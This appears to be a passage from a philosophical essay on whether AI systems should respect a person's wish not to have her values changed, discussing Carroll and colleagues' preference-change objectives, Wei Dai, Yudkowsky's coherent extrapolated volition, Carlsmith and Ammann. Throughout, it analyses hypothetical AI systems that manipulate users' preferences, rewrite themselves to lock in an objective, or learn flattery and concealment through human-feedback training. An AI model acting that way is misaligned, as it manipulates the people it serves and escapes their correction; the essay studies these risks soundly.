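By the values she holds in each period, they are:

- Leaving her alone: 10 × 10 = 100
- Making her posthuman: 2 + 9 × 50 = 452
- Showing her the films: 9 + 9 × 59 = 540

Once the films are available, an AI that uses the second set of totals will keep Ana human. It still gives no weight to her wish as such, and it could strengthen or erase the wish, whichever gave the higher total. If the films raised her rating only to 40, they would score 360 and the AI would make her posthuman.

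Neither version of Ana wants the AI to include the films. Present Ana scores ten periods at 90 with the films and 100 without them, and the Ana who loves human life intensely would score the same periods at 590 and 600. Yet adding up the ratings period by period makes the films by far the best option. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with this structure and argue that when all of a person's possible reward functions agree, an AI should respect that agreement.

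Someone who cares only about welfare could reply that Ana would be happier if she loved her life more. But her 60 might measure only the strength of a desire that the AI gave her, as in Parfit's drug case.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when a person's preferences change. In Ana's case, these objectives give the scores below, assuming that her values would stay the same without the AI and that posthuman Ana wouldn't mind the films.

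| Objective | Ratings that count | Leave alone | Make posthuman | Show films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds in each period | 100 | 452 | 540 |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | 100 | 500 | 590 |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds in each period, but the AI may not alter how they develop | 100 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
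| Myopic reward | Her present ones, for one period at a time | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen in advance, here the posthuman one | 10 | 500 | 10 |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, each with a veto | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under five of the eight, the AI leaves Ana alone, and it would under privileged reward too if we privileged her present values. But each of them gives the wrong result in some other case.

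**Real-time reward** judges each moment by the person's values at the time, which can seem fair. An AI maximizing it would make Bob a conspiracy theorist if the horizon were three steps or more, because he loses 100 points in the first step but gains 100 in each later one.

**Final reward** relies on hindsight, which is attractive because people often judge better after the event. It turns the argument from later approval into a formula, and it gives an AI even more freedom to influence people than real-time reward does. Ana's rating of 2 for her first posthuman period no longer counts, because it is replaced by posthuman Ana's rating of that period, which is also 50. Bob's AI would convert him even if it had only one step.

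**Initial reward** scores outcomes by people's original ratings, so changing those ratings can't raise the score. This seems to remove any reason to influence people, but an AI can still change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The AI pushes him to become one, but he hates it and rates each period −10. The AI keeps pushing because, by his original ratings, he is living the life he wanted.

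Initial reward can also lead an AI to prevent people from changing their minds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana, if left alone, will decide for herself after five periods to become posthuman. By her present ratings, this would lower the score by 8 points in each of the last five periods, or 40 in all. Leaving her alone would therefore score 80 on average, while showing her the films would score 90 if they rule out a change of mind. Asking her again every year wouldn't help, because after a year of films she would say she loved human life more than ever.

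**Natural shifts reward** avoids some of this lock-in. If Ana would have come to want posthuman life without the AI, her later ratings count. But the objective gives the AI no credit for helping people grow in ways they wouldn't have without it, and it still fails Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. "Natural" means only "without this AI", so if Ana's employer and friends would have pressed her into getting a chip, the resulting values count as natural.

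**Constrained real-time reward** forbids the AI from altering how a person's values develop. This protects Ana, but it would also stop a tutor from getting her to enjoy mathematics. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it selects is to do nothing.

**Myopic reward** counts only immediate benefits, so the AI has no reason to change people for the sake of later ones. It can still influence them if the benefit is immediate. For example, a misleading headline gets a click now, even if it leaves the reader disillusioned with the whole site.

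**Privileged reward** works well if we choose the right values, but someone has to choose them. Carroll and colleagues place extrapolated volition in this category because it would serve what people would want after ideal reflection. Serving a single set of values can also change the person who holds them, as Derek's case shows.

ParetoUD allows an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. It then picks an option that can't be improved by one set of values without becoming worse by another. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. Unlike Pettigrew's weighted sum, this method doesn't require us to put the values of different selves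 on a common scale.

The rule's weakness is that it often permits no action. It also gives a veto to people who would exist only if the AI created them. If the AI could turn Ana into someone who hated all help from machines, that possible Ana would veto everything it might do for the real Ana, even curing her arthritis. An AI with more ways of changing people could therefore do less for them.

### The same numbers, opposite judgements

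Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula, including a ninth objective, could be relied on to give the right result in every case. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges and is glad of them. Her ratings are the same as Bob's: 10 and −100 before, 100 and −100 after. Many people would nudge Diana but few would convert Bob, and a formula that uses only the ratings has to treat the two cases alike.

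We could add more facts to the description, such as that the conspiracy theories are false or that Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept this for simple cases, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant for a system that deals with millions of people. An AI that knows only Ana's four ratings (10, 2, 50 and 1) can't tell whether it would be acting like Diana's trainer or like the AI that converts Bob. It would also need to know which ways of changing people are legitimate, and Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann's work on that question.

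In their model, people also can't directly state a preference about their own future preferences. Ana can give a low rating to what the AI does, but she can't separately rate becoming someone who no longer loves her sister. She might try to protect herself by rating the first posthuman period at −10,000, but this would work only until posthuman Ana, who wants the change to go ahead, rated each of her nine periods at 2,000. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and note that neither side would have a reason to stop.

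### How ordinary training can reward influence

Developers rarely choose among these objectives. They usually train a system to maximise one reward function, as if people's preferences were fixed. But the rewards come from people, who react according to what they value at the time. If a recommender system gets a point whenever Ana clicks, its points in June depend on what she likes in June. If some posts in May make her easier to please in June, training can make the system more likely to show such posts, even if it has no concept of a preference. Carroll and colleagues conclude that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time are in effect maximising real-time reward.

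Developers of chatbots often ask people to compare finished answers and then train the chatbot to produce the kind they prefer. People judge the answers after reading them, when any persuasion has already had its effect. This method is close to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues think it may help explain why chatbots flatter people or hide information from them. Developers can instead learn what people want at the start and train a system on that record, which is closer to initial reward. Both comparisons are rough and depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can work out a person's condition from what it observes.

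How far ahead a system plans also matters. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for simple cases in which an AI can change a person's reward function once, irreversibly. If her long-run average rating would be higher after the change than under any policy that avoided it, then maximising real-time reward means making the change once the planning horizon is long enough. Two periods are enough in Ana's case, where changing her preferences scores 52 and leaving them alone scores 20.

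A horizon of one period would protect Ana, but it would encourage misleading headlines. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to discourage clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system learn to addict people, though whether real recommenders do this is an open question.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a system recommends one video at a time, choosing the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If developers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving like a system that plans the whole session.

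### Whose preferences, and when?

The same difficulty arises for an AI that serves everyone. Preference utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies people's preferences. In 2007 a member of an online utilitarian forum asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai (2010) takes up this question in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*. If an AI added up the satisfaction of everyone who ever lived, it might persuade us to be content with the world as it is, or it might kill us all and create people who were easier to satisfy.

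One commenter, Hal Finney, thought persuasion was probably a limited danger because people can only be persuaded so far. Wei Dai replied that the AI would modify us physically instead.

A natural solution is to count only the people who exist when the AI decides. But people are born and die, so the AI's objective would keep changing. If the AI could rewrite its own program, it would best serve its current objective by making today's list of people permanent. The whole future would then depend on the preferences of whoever happened to be alive that day.

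This can happen with one person too. Suppose Ana's AI makes each decision using the ratings she holds at the time. At 40, she rates human life at 10 and posthuman life at 2. The AI foresees that she may change her mind at 50 and that it would then help her become posthuman, which is a loss by her ratings at 40. It could prevent this by rewriting itself to use those ratings permanently, or by showing her the films so that she never changes her mind.

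Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself, because an objective that varies over time isn't the same as one fixed at today's values. His objection is right if the original objective scored each year by the ratings people hold in that year. But in Ana's case that objective is real-time reward, so the AI would again gain by changing her ratings.

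The AI could also act on her present ratings at every moment and plan as if they would never change. It would have no reason to rewrite itself or to set out to change her. But it would still push Derek into poetry and stop only after finding that he hated it.

The most promising reply is that people alive today care about more than their own lives. A commenter called wedrifid pointed out that many of them care about future people, so an AI that served their preferences would also look after future people. Similarly, if Ana at 40 wants to be free to change her mind, an AI that permanently served the Ana of 40 would leave her free to do so. But this reply works only if the AI's objective can include a wish about how her values develop, and Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such a wish only indirectly.

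Wei Dai also considers the economist Robin Hanson's idea of counting the preferences of past, future and merely possible people. If every possible set of preferences had equal weight, they would cancel out, since each has an opposite. So someone would still have to choose the weights.

### Evidence from people and simulations

No experiment has tested a change as deep as becoming posthuman. Researchers have studied how people's answers shift over several days, how conversations with AI affect opinions, and how simulated people behave under stated assumptions.

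In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants judged 60 pairs of patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

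On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when they found the choice difficult. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes weren't just random noise. But it is weak evidence of a real change of mind, because someone almost indifferent between two patients would also switch more often by chance.

These changes made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained several kinds of AI model on the participants' choices and compared the 153 least consistent people with the 147 most consistent. The inconsistent group's error rate was 16 percentage points higher in one type of model and 5 points higher in another, a version of GPT-2. For the inconsistent group, a model trained on one session also became less accurate over later sessions in three of four tests.

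Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. An AI should take account of the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The same would apply to Ana if her answer about posthuman life moved from 2 to 12 in a fortnight. The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and their preferences might change more over a longer period.

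There is better evidence that AI can influence people's opinions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, summarise three earlier experiments:

- Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found in a randomised experiment that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy.
- Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months.
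- Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person.

More capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so its result is a poor guide to how persuasive AI can be now. Few people would object to the second experiment, which is Bob's story in reverse. All three experiments mainly measured opinions, which can change while what someone wants for its own sake stays the same.

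Tomašev and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, also simulated what could happen over a longer period if everyone had a personal assistant. The simulation has 1,000 pairs of users and assistants and normally runs for 10,000 steps. Each user's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. At every step, the assistant updates its picture of the user, and four forces move the user's values: random exploration, the average values of her neighbours, the assistant's picture of her, and the values that best fit her surroundings. The surroundings drift slowly and sometimes change abruptly.

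The assistant's picture is always slightly out of date, so it pulls the user towards the person she used to be. Tomašev and colleagues derive how far her values lag behind for a single user whose surroundings change at a steady speed:

lag = speed × (*a* + *u*) ÷ (*u* × *e*)

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and *e* is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings. With the default values of 0.1 for *u* and 0.05 for *e*, a user whose assistant has no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 puts her 40 steps behind, and a pull of 0.5 puts her 120 steps behind. If the assistant with a pull of 0.5 updated five times as fast, she would be only 40 steps behind.

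She might not notice the problem, because the gap between her values and the assistant's picture of them depends only on the speed of change and how fast the assistant updates. With the default settings, that gap is 10 steps whether she is 40 or 120 steps behind her surroundings, so the assistant seems to understand her equally well in both cases. In the simulation, people with a strong pull stayed far behind after a severe shock and kept using their assistants heavily, while people with a weak pull recovered quickly.

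The simulation shows that a system can hold people back just by serving an old record of what they wanted. It can't show that real assistants pull users towards their past values, because no people took part and the equations assume that pull. The films entrench Ana's wish by making it stronger, but an assistant could also entrench it by continuing to treat her as the person she was at 40.

The simulation also assumes there is a best set of values for any surroundings, and counts distance from it as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues say they aren't making an ethical claim, and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. But if most people around Ana became posthuman, and the values that best fitted her surroundings became posthuman too, the model would count her wish to remain human as a failure to adapt. It would score an assistant that helped her keep that wish as harming her.

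## Would an AI guided by idealised preferences respect the wish?

An AI that serves an old record of what Ana wanted can hold her back, and one that serves whatever she comes to want has a reason to change her. The AI could instead serve what she would want if she were wiser. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), is the best-known plan of this kind. It proposes that a superintelligent AI should start by estimating what humanity would want after a great deal of learning and growing up, and then act on that. It describes a goal but not how to build a system that pursues it. Yudkowsky also warned that he might scrap the idea within a year.

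### What the AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. This is much like Ron's mistake about the two medicines. But Yudkowsky goes well beyond correcting mistakes of fact, because his AI would predict what people would want under four conditions:

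1. They knew more. Fred would know which box held the diamond.
2. They thought faster. This also covers thinking better, with "more neurons" if necessary. Someone who planned to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. They were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, when the real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The AI would then leave the murder out of his volition.
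4. They had grown up farther together. People influence one another, so the AI would model Fred living among others rather than thinking alone in a padded cell.

Any of these conditions could alter Ana's wish to remain human. More knowledge might lead her to rate posthuman life higher than 2. The third condition would remove the wish if she dislikes her own timidity and a braver Ana wouldn't mind the change, but it would probably strengthen the wish if she is proud of loving her sister. The fourth condition could matter most, because Ana mainly wants to stay with her sister, who might choose posthuman life after they had talked about it for fifty years.

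The AI would then look for coherence, which means strong agreement between many people's volitions without strong opposition. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. Where the future depends on choices that people haven't yet made, the AI should leave their options open.

Yudkowsky also requires the AI to extrapolate people as they wish, counting only the desires and traits they would want it to count. It should interpret the result as they wish too, which may mean rewriting its own program. If people's extrapolated volitions opposed the whole arrangement, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

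### Spread, muddle and distance

Two of Yudkowsky's three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation are spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow and nobody can find out in advance whether you will. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one but complain if you didn't.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At a medium distance, you would need a long education, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible.

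Ana isn't obviously confused. She is the opposite of the person with the banana, because she would be content with whichever life she got. The relevant measure in her case is distance.

Yudkowsky favours short distances when people help one another. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should trust a politician who claims to serve Fred's volition while Fred protests. This rule would protect Ana completely, since she has heard the case for changing and still says no.

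But Yudkowsky doesn't apply the rule to the AI. He defends it by saying that humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives, and an AI might have neither fault. His protection is therefore much weaker than Groll's, which doesn't depend on how good the helper's judgement is.

### A judge who is already posthuman

To find out what Ana would want if she had more neurons and decades of extra thought, the AI has to model someone who has them. That person would be posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Yudkowsky accepts that a long enough extrapolation may end in a "Power", his term for a being too alien for the present person to understand.

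Suppose the AI models four versions of Ana and asks how each would rate the two lives for the actual Ana:

| Version of Ana | What the AI adds | Human life | Posthuman life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Nothing | 10 | 2 |
| Informed | The relevant facts | 10 | 7 |
| Experienced | Fifty more years of thought and company | 10 | 9 |
| Enhanced | A far more powerful brain | 1 | 50 |

The AI leaves Ana alone if it follows any of the first three and changes her if it follows the fourth. It may have predicted all four correctly, but if it follows the enhanced Ana, it lets a posthuman settle the dispute over whether Ana should become posthuman.

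The enhanced Ana wouldn't have to favour the change. Like Railton's ideal adviser, she could enjoy her own powers and still advise the actual Ana to grow old with her sister. Her advice would depend on what survives the enhancement. She might rate human life at 10 for the actual Ana if her love for her sister stays as strong as before, but probably not if that love fades as her brain improves.

The AI may also be unable to check. Yudkowsky worries that a detailed enough simulation of a person would itself be a person, and a ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals. He thinks predictions about humanity as a whole might still be good enough. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. That would help with a decision about everyone, but it wouldn't show whether Ana was in the majority.

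### Listening harder for "no"

Yudkowsky's first safeguard against distant judges was to have the AI trust their warnings more than their recommendations. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

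He gives no figures and applies the idea to humanity's combined volitions, but we can try it on one person at a time. Suppose the AI keeps 10% of the strength of a long-distance "do this" and 80% of a long-distance "don't". The enhanced Ana prefers the change by 49 points, which the AI reduces to 4.9. The present Ana prefers to stay human by 8 points, so the AI leaves her alone. Ben wants to be posthuman by 8 points, but suppose an enhanced Ben would warn against it by 49. The AI reduces that warning only to 39.2 points, which still outweighs Ben's 8, so it stops him.

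This protects Ana only if the AI treats the enhanced Ana's advice as a recommendation. The enhanced Ana might equally say, "Don't let her die at 85." Her preference would then count as a warning worth 39.2 points, and the AI would make Ana posthuman. The safeguard also needs a rule about which outcomes count as leaving things as they are.

Yudkowsky also removed the safeguard from the AI's initial design. Before publishing, he added that such rules might belong in a world people later chose to live in, but that building them in from the start could make a flawed first design too hard to replace. Extrapolated humanity could restore the rules, and Ana would have this protection only if it did.

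### Which Ana sets the limits?

Ana may have a view about the procedure as well as about the two lives. Suppose she tells the AI, "You can work out what I'd want if I knew the facts, but I don't want anyone with a superhuman brain deciding for me, even if she used to be me." The AI is supposed to extrapolate her preferences in the way she wishes, so it should stop before it reaches the enhanced version of her, and leave her human.

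But it matters which Ana the AI consults about the procedure. Yudkowsky says the extrapolation has to begin with the present person, because nobody can define wisdom by asking what she would think if she were already wiser. The AI should ask what Ana would count as wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, then ask that wiser Ana the same question, and so on. The present Ana's limit therefore applies at the first stage, but at the second, an Ana who has thought for fifty years might decide the limit was timid and drop it. The AI could then model the enhanced Ana, who rates posthuman life at 50.

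The outcome therefore depends on whether the design lets later versions of Ana remove a limit that the present Ana has set. If it doesn't, her wish not to have a posthuman judge survives the extrapolation. If it does, the wish survives only as long as each new version agrees with it.

Making every limit permanent would be a mistake. Someone who distrusts doctors might forbid the AI to consult any version of him who has studied medicine, and so keep asking for the wrong drug. A better design would let the AI model any version of Ana to gain information, but let only the present Ana authorise a change to herself. The AI could tell the present Ana whatever she could understand of what the enhanced Ana knew. If she then changed her mind, she would have been persuaded in the ordinary way.

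In Yudkowsky's own proposal, by contrast, the AI would "shut up and help". He guesses that it would hurt people if the AI argued with them or even showed its reasoning, because they ought to develop their own philosophies. That might suit background improvements that nobody objects to, but it would be alarming for Ana, because the AI could make her posthuman on the authority of an idealised self she had never heard from.

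As a last check, Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a person, the "Last Judge", to look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the AI off. He isn't sure this is wise, because he expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us. Among other possibilities, he suggests that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not", and he points out that Americans in 1800 would have recoiled from much of American life in 2000. This is a fair warning against trusting our disgust. But many of those Americans would have objected to other people's freedom, such as the freedom to marry someone of another race, whereas Ana objects to what someone would do to her own body and mind.

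### Choosing how to idealise

Even a perfectly built AI would need to know which way of idealising preferences to use. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. He had leaned towards this view but came to doubt that it provides a single authoritative standard.

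His best-known example is "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, which compute something no human can grasp. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The actual Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe might see something precious that Joe can't, or his values might have become alien despite his human past. We can't tell which by checking his advice against Joe's true values, because on the view in question those values are whatever the right idealisation produces.

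So we first have to pick the right idealisation, and Carlsmith considers three ways of doing it.

We could look for a procedure that is best for everyone, whatever they value. Full information is the obvious candidate, but it doesn't tell Ana how to weigh her love of her sister against her curiosity. The usual method in ethics is to adjust general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but someone still has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, and no fact about the world determines that. Carlsmith also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps construct a godlike mind that began as an ant, but few people would think its opinions revealed what the ant really wanted.

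Or we could use the procedure that Ana herself favours. This fits the spirit of the view, but she may be undecided about procedures too, or her preference may depend on which books she has read lately. She can also be mistaken about which procedure to use. If she favours a method of reflection and then learns that it would end her love for her sister, she might sensibly question the method rather than give up the love.

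Finally, asking which procedure an idealised Ana would choose is circular until we have said how to idealise her. Her endorsement of the procedure that produced her isn't enough to justify it either. If an AI brainwashed someone into wanting only paperclips, he could easily look back on the brainwashing as an improvement. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. The enhanced Ana's approval of her own enhancement has the same weakness.

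So if an AI reports that Ana would want posthuman life on reflection, it has to say which kind of reflection it means. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. If a posthuman's memoir regularly weakened readers' attachment to human life in a similar way, one AI might include it in what the idealised Ana has read, because she is supposed to know everything relevant. Another might exclude it as a kind of mental hijacking. Each AI would have made a value judgement before predicting what Ana would want.

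### Three replies

One reply is to use many idealisation procedures and rely on whatever they agree about. Carlsmith thinks this might resolve much of the problem. Few plausible versions of him would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, even if his idealised versions disagree about much else. An AI could safely handle Ron's request for the wrong medicine this way. But if Ana's informed and experienced versions favour human life and her enhanced versions favour posthuman life, there is no agreement to rely on. The AI could count the versions on each side, but the result would depend on how many of each kind it had chosen to model.

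A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests moving in "baby steps", with each version of a person approving the next. Ana might first approve a version of herself who isn't tired or frightened, and let that version decide what to add. This seems better than going straight to a galaxy-sized brain. But the commenter admits that the method loses its value soon after the most obvious problems are fixed, and that even the first steps involve value judgements. It could also go wrong in the same way as the thirty upgrades. Ana would be better protected if the present Ana had to approve every step. The process would then stop when she could no longer understand what she was approving, which is roughly where Yudkowsky's long distance begins.

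In reply, Carlsmith accepts that the answer is partly a decision. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact, and he can choose how to respond to it. Idealised selves are useful as advisers, and a person can listen to some more than others, but none has final authority.

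Carlsmith still allows for ordinary errors like Ron's, so people can't dismiss advice just because they dislike it. They have to make a decision when the facts are clear but their values still conflict.

If Carlsmith is right, an AI that picked an idealisation for Ana and acted on the result would be making part of her decision for her, not just predicting it. It could avoid this by showing her how several versions of herself would choose, explaining how it constructed each one, and letting her decide which to trust.

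### When people would disagree

On reflection, some people would probably choose to become posthuman and others wouldn't. Yudkowsky hopes extrapolation would remove many disagreements, because they often rest on mistakes of fact, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks goodwill adds up across people in a way that hatred doesn't, because people who love everyone want much the same thing, while hostile groups want opposite things. But shared goodwill doesn't guarantee agreement about becoming posthuman, since Ana can love everyone and still not want to be posthuman.

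Yudkowsky says the AI mustn't force people's volitions to cohere if they don't. It may find that humanity doesn't want anything in particular. He also guesses that people would want the AI to provide something like emergency first aid, without taking over decisions about their future. An AI that acted this way would probably leave Ana alone.

The danger for Ana is a shared change that most people welcome. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity might choose a small set of new background rules for the world. One of the present rules is that people age, weaken and die, which he calls the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer. If 95% of extrapolated people agreed and the AI abolished ageing for everyone, Ana would lose the life she wanted to share with her sister, even though no one had set out to override her in particular.

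One could avoid this by giving each person's volition authority over that person's own life. Yudkowsky replies that this might be a good final arrangement but is a bad place to start. A collective system could decide to give power to individuals, whereas a system built on individual control might have no way to correct its own rules about who counts as an individual. He gives the example of a six-month-old, who has no wish to become a normal adult. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's volition might turn the infant into something no parent would recognise.

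The reply is convincing about infants, but Ana is an adult who has said what she wants. The designers could require an adult's present agreement before the AI alters her mind, and leave harder cases to a later, collective decision. Yudkowsky would resist this too. He expects extrapolated humanity to adopt something like a bill of rights, but thinks that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He also admits that, under his plan, 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. His modesty is reasonable, but it leaves Ana to bear the risk. If a rule requiring her agreement turned out to be mistaken, people could repeal it later, and she could still benefit if she were alive. Wrongly leaving the rule out could be much harder to repair.

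In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky says that the most painful memories of his life are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He still thinks he must not build his individualism into the AI, because that would impose his values on everyone else. In the comments, Robin Hanson objects that even a very impartial plan is one person's preference about how the world should go, and that many people would see an attempt to put them under such an AI as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replies that this is like saying that someone who divides a pie into equal shares wants to control the pie.

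The comparison works for things that people have to share. Humanity may need one answer about how to divide the solar system's resources, or whether anyone may create conscious beings in order to torture them, but it doesn't need one about whether to be posthuman, any more than about whether to have children. If 70% of people would choose the change on reflection and 30% wouldn't, the AI could help the first group and leave the second alone. Many people in both groups might also agree that nobody should make the choice for anyone else. In a later essay on who should control future values, Carlsmith similarly stresses that our values include tolerance and helpfulness towards people whose values differ.

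This wouldn't remove every conflict, because Ana wants to grow old with her sister, who might choose the change. But Ana's wish gives the AI no right to keep her sister human.

### Aliens who want to end suffering

*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) is a science fiction novella in which humans are the target of a well-meant improvement. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children and regard this as the foundation of morality. The Super Happy People, who are far more powerful than humans, can't bear suffering and want to remove it from the other two species. They offer a compromise in which each species takes on some of the others' values. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment and come to want to eat infants, though only infants that had never been conscious.

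The story has two endings. In one, the aliens alter humanity. In the other, the crew destroy a star to cut off the aliens' route, killing fifteen billion people. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a fan wiki, readers commonly think the first ending is better. They may have been comparing the alteration with fifteen billion deaths, so they could still think the aliens were wrong.

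Changing the details of an invented story can help readers work out what they object to, though the story can't show what an AI should do. Suppose the aliens asked each adult for permission and left alone anyone who refused. A reader who no longer minded would have been objecting mainly to the compulsion. Suppose instead that the aliens altered everyone but removed only agony, leaving people able to grieve and to struggle for things. A reader who found that acceptable would have been worried about what humans would lose. A reader who objected to both versions might simply want humans to stay as they are.

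The Babyeaters make a simple rule against interference hard to defend. Most readers probably want someone to save the children, even though adult Babyeaters sincerely value eating them and might still value it after long reflection. The Super Happy People judge human parents similarly, for letting their children feel pain they never agreed to. Ana can consistently support rescuing the Babyeaters' children and refuse to be altered herself, since her wish concerns only her own life. Her position would be harder to defend if she had a daughter in severe pain and refused to let the aliens treat the girl.

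## Which ways of changing people's values are legitimate?

A reader who would accept the aliens' alterations if the aliens asked permission first objects to the method of change, not the result. Nora Ammann builds on this distinction in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts on AI and human values. She argues that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that secretly wore away Ana's wish to remain human would cause an illegitimate change. If it kept showing her films to stop her from outgrowing the wish, it would prevent a legitimate one.

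Ammann takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns procedures. A government that won a fair election is legitimate even if its policies are foolish. Similarly, a person can acquire bad values legitimately. Looking at how a change happened lets us assess it without first deciding whether to judge it by the old values or the new ones.

### Three people who come to love jazz

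Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and he comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and she comes to love it because the cult uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. They end up with the same new value, but most people would object only to what happened to Elsa.

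Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination. Daniel chose to explore jazz and could have slowed down, stopped or tried something else at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct what happened to her.

Finley's case falls between clearly legitimate and clearly illegitimate ways of changing someone's values. A recommender system shows Finley video after video about jazz until Finley is obsessed with it. Finley never set out to like jazz. The system serves a company's commercial aims and may encourage compulsive watching. But nobody drugged Finley, who could have turned the videos off.

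If an AI changed Ana while she objected, her case would be like Elsa's. If she accepted thirty upgrades without asking where they led, it would be more like Finley's. The criterion also has a weakness. After twenty upgrades, Ana might have excellent control over her own mind and be able to stop whenever she liked, but no longer have the values that would make her want to stop.

Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education. These will be difficult cases, because a toddler doesn't choose to learn to share, and few people think her parents wrong her by teaching her.

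### Medication and unforeseeable effects

One commenter on the jazz examples tried several simpler rules and found a problem with each. One was that a change is illegitimate if it comes from something that physically interferes with the brain, as when an iron rod through the skull changes someone's personality. This would rule out heroin, but also antidepressants, which can change what a depressed person cares about. Another was that a drug's effects on someone's values are legitimate if the person took it voluntarily. But a drug that helps most patients could give one man schizophrenia, which he never agreed to even though he chose to take the drug.

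We could require people to approve of the foreseeable effects of a change to their values before it happens. One commenter imagines offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a mass murderer. If he accepts, he will find the next pill a little easier to take. He could sign an agreement to stop after the first, but the later Gandhi might object, and the commenter doesn't know whether holding him to the agreement would be legitimate.

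The man with schizophrenia suffered a terrible change, but if his doctor told him about the risk, nobody wronged him. Nobody can foresee everything that becoming posthuman would do to Ana or Ben, so if a change were legitimate only when the person foresaw all its effects, Ben could never legitimately become posthuman. A more reasonable rule would require the AI to tell him which effects are unknown, watch for harm and stop if he asked.

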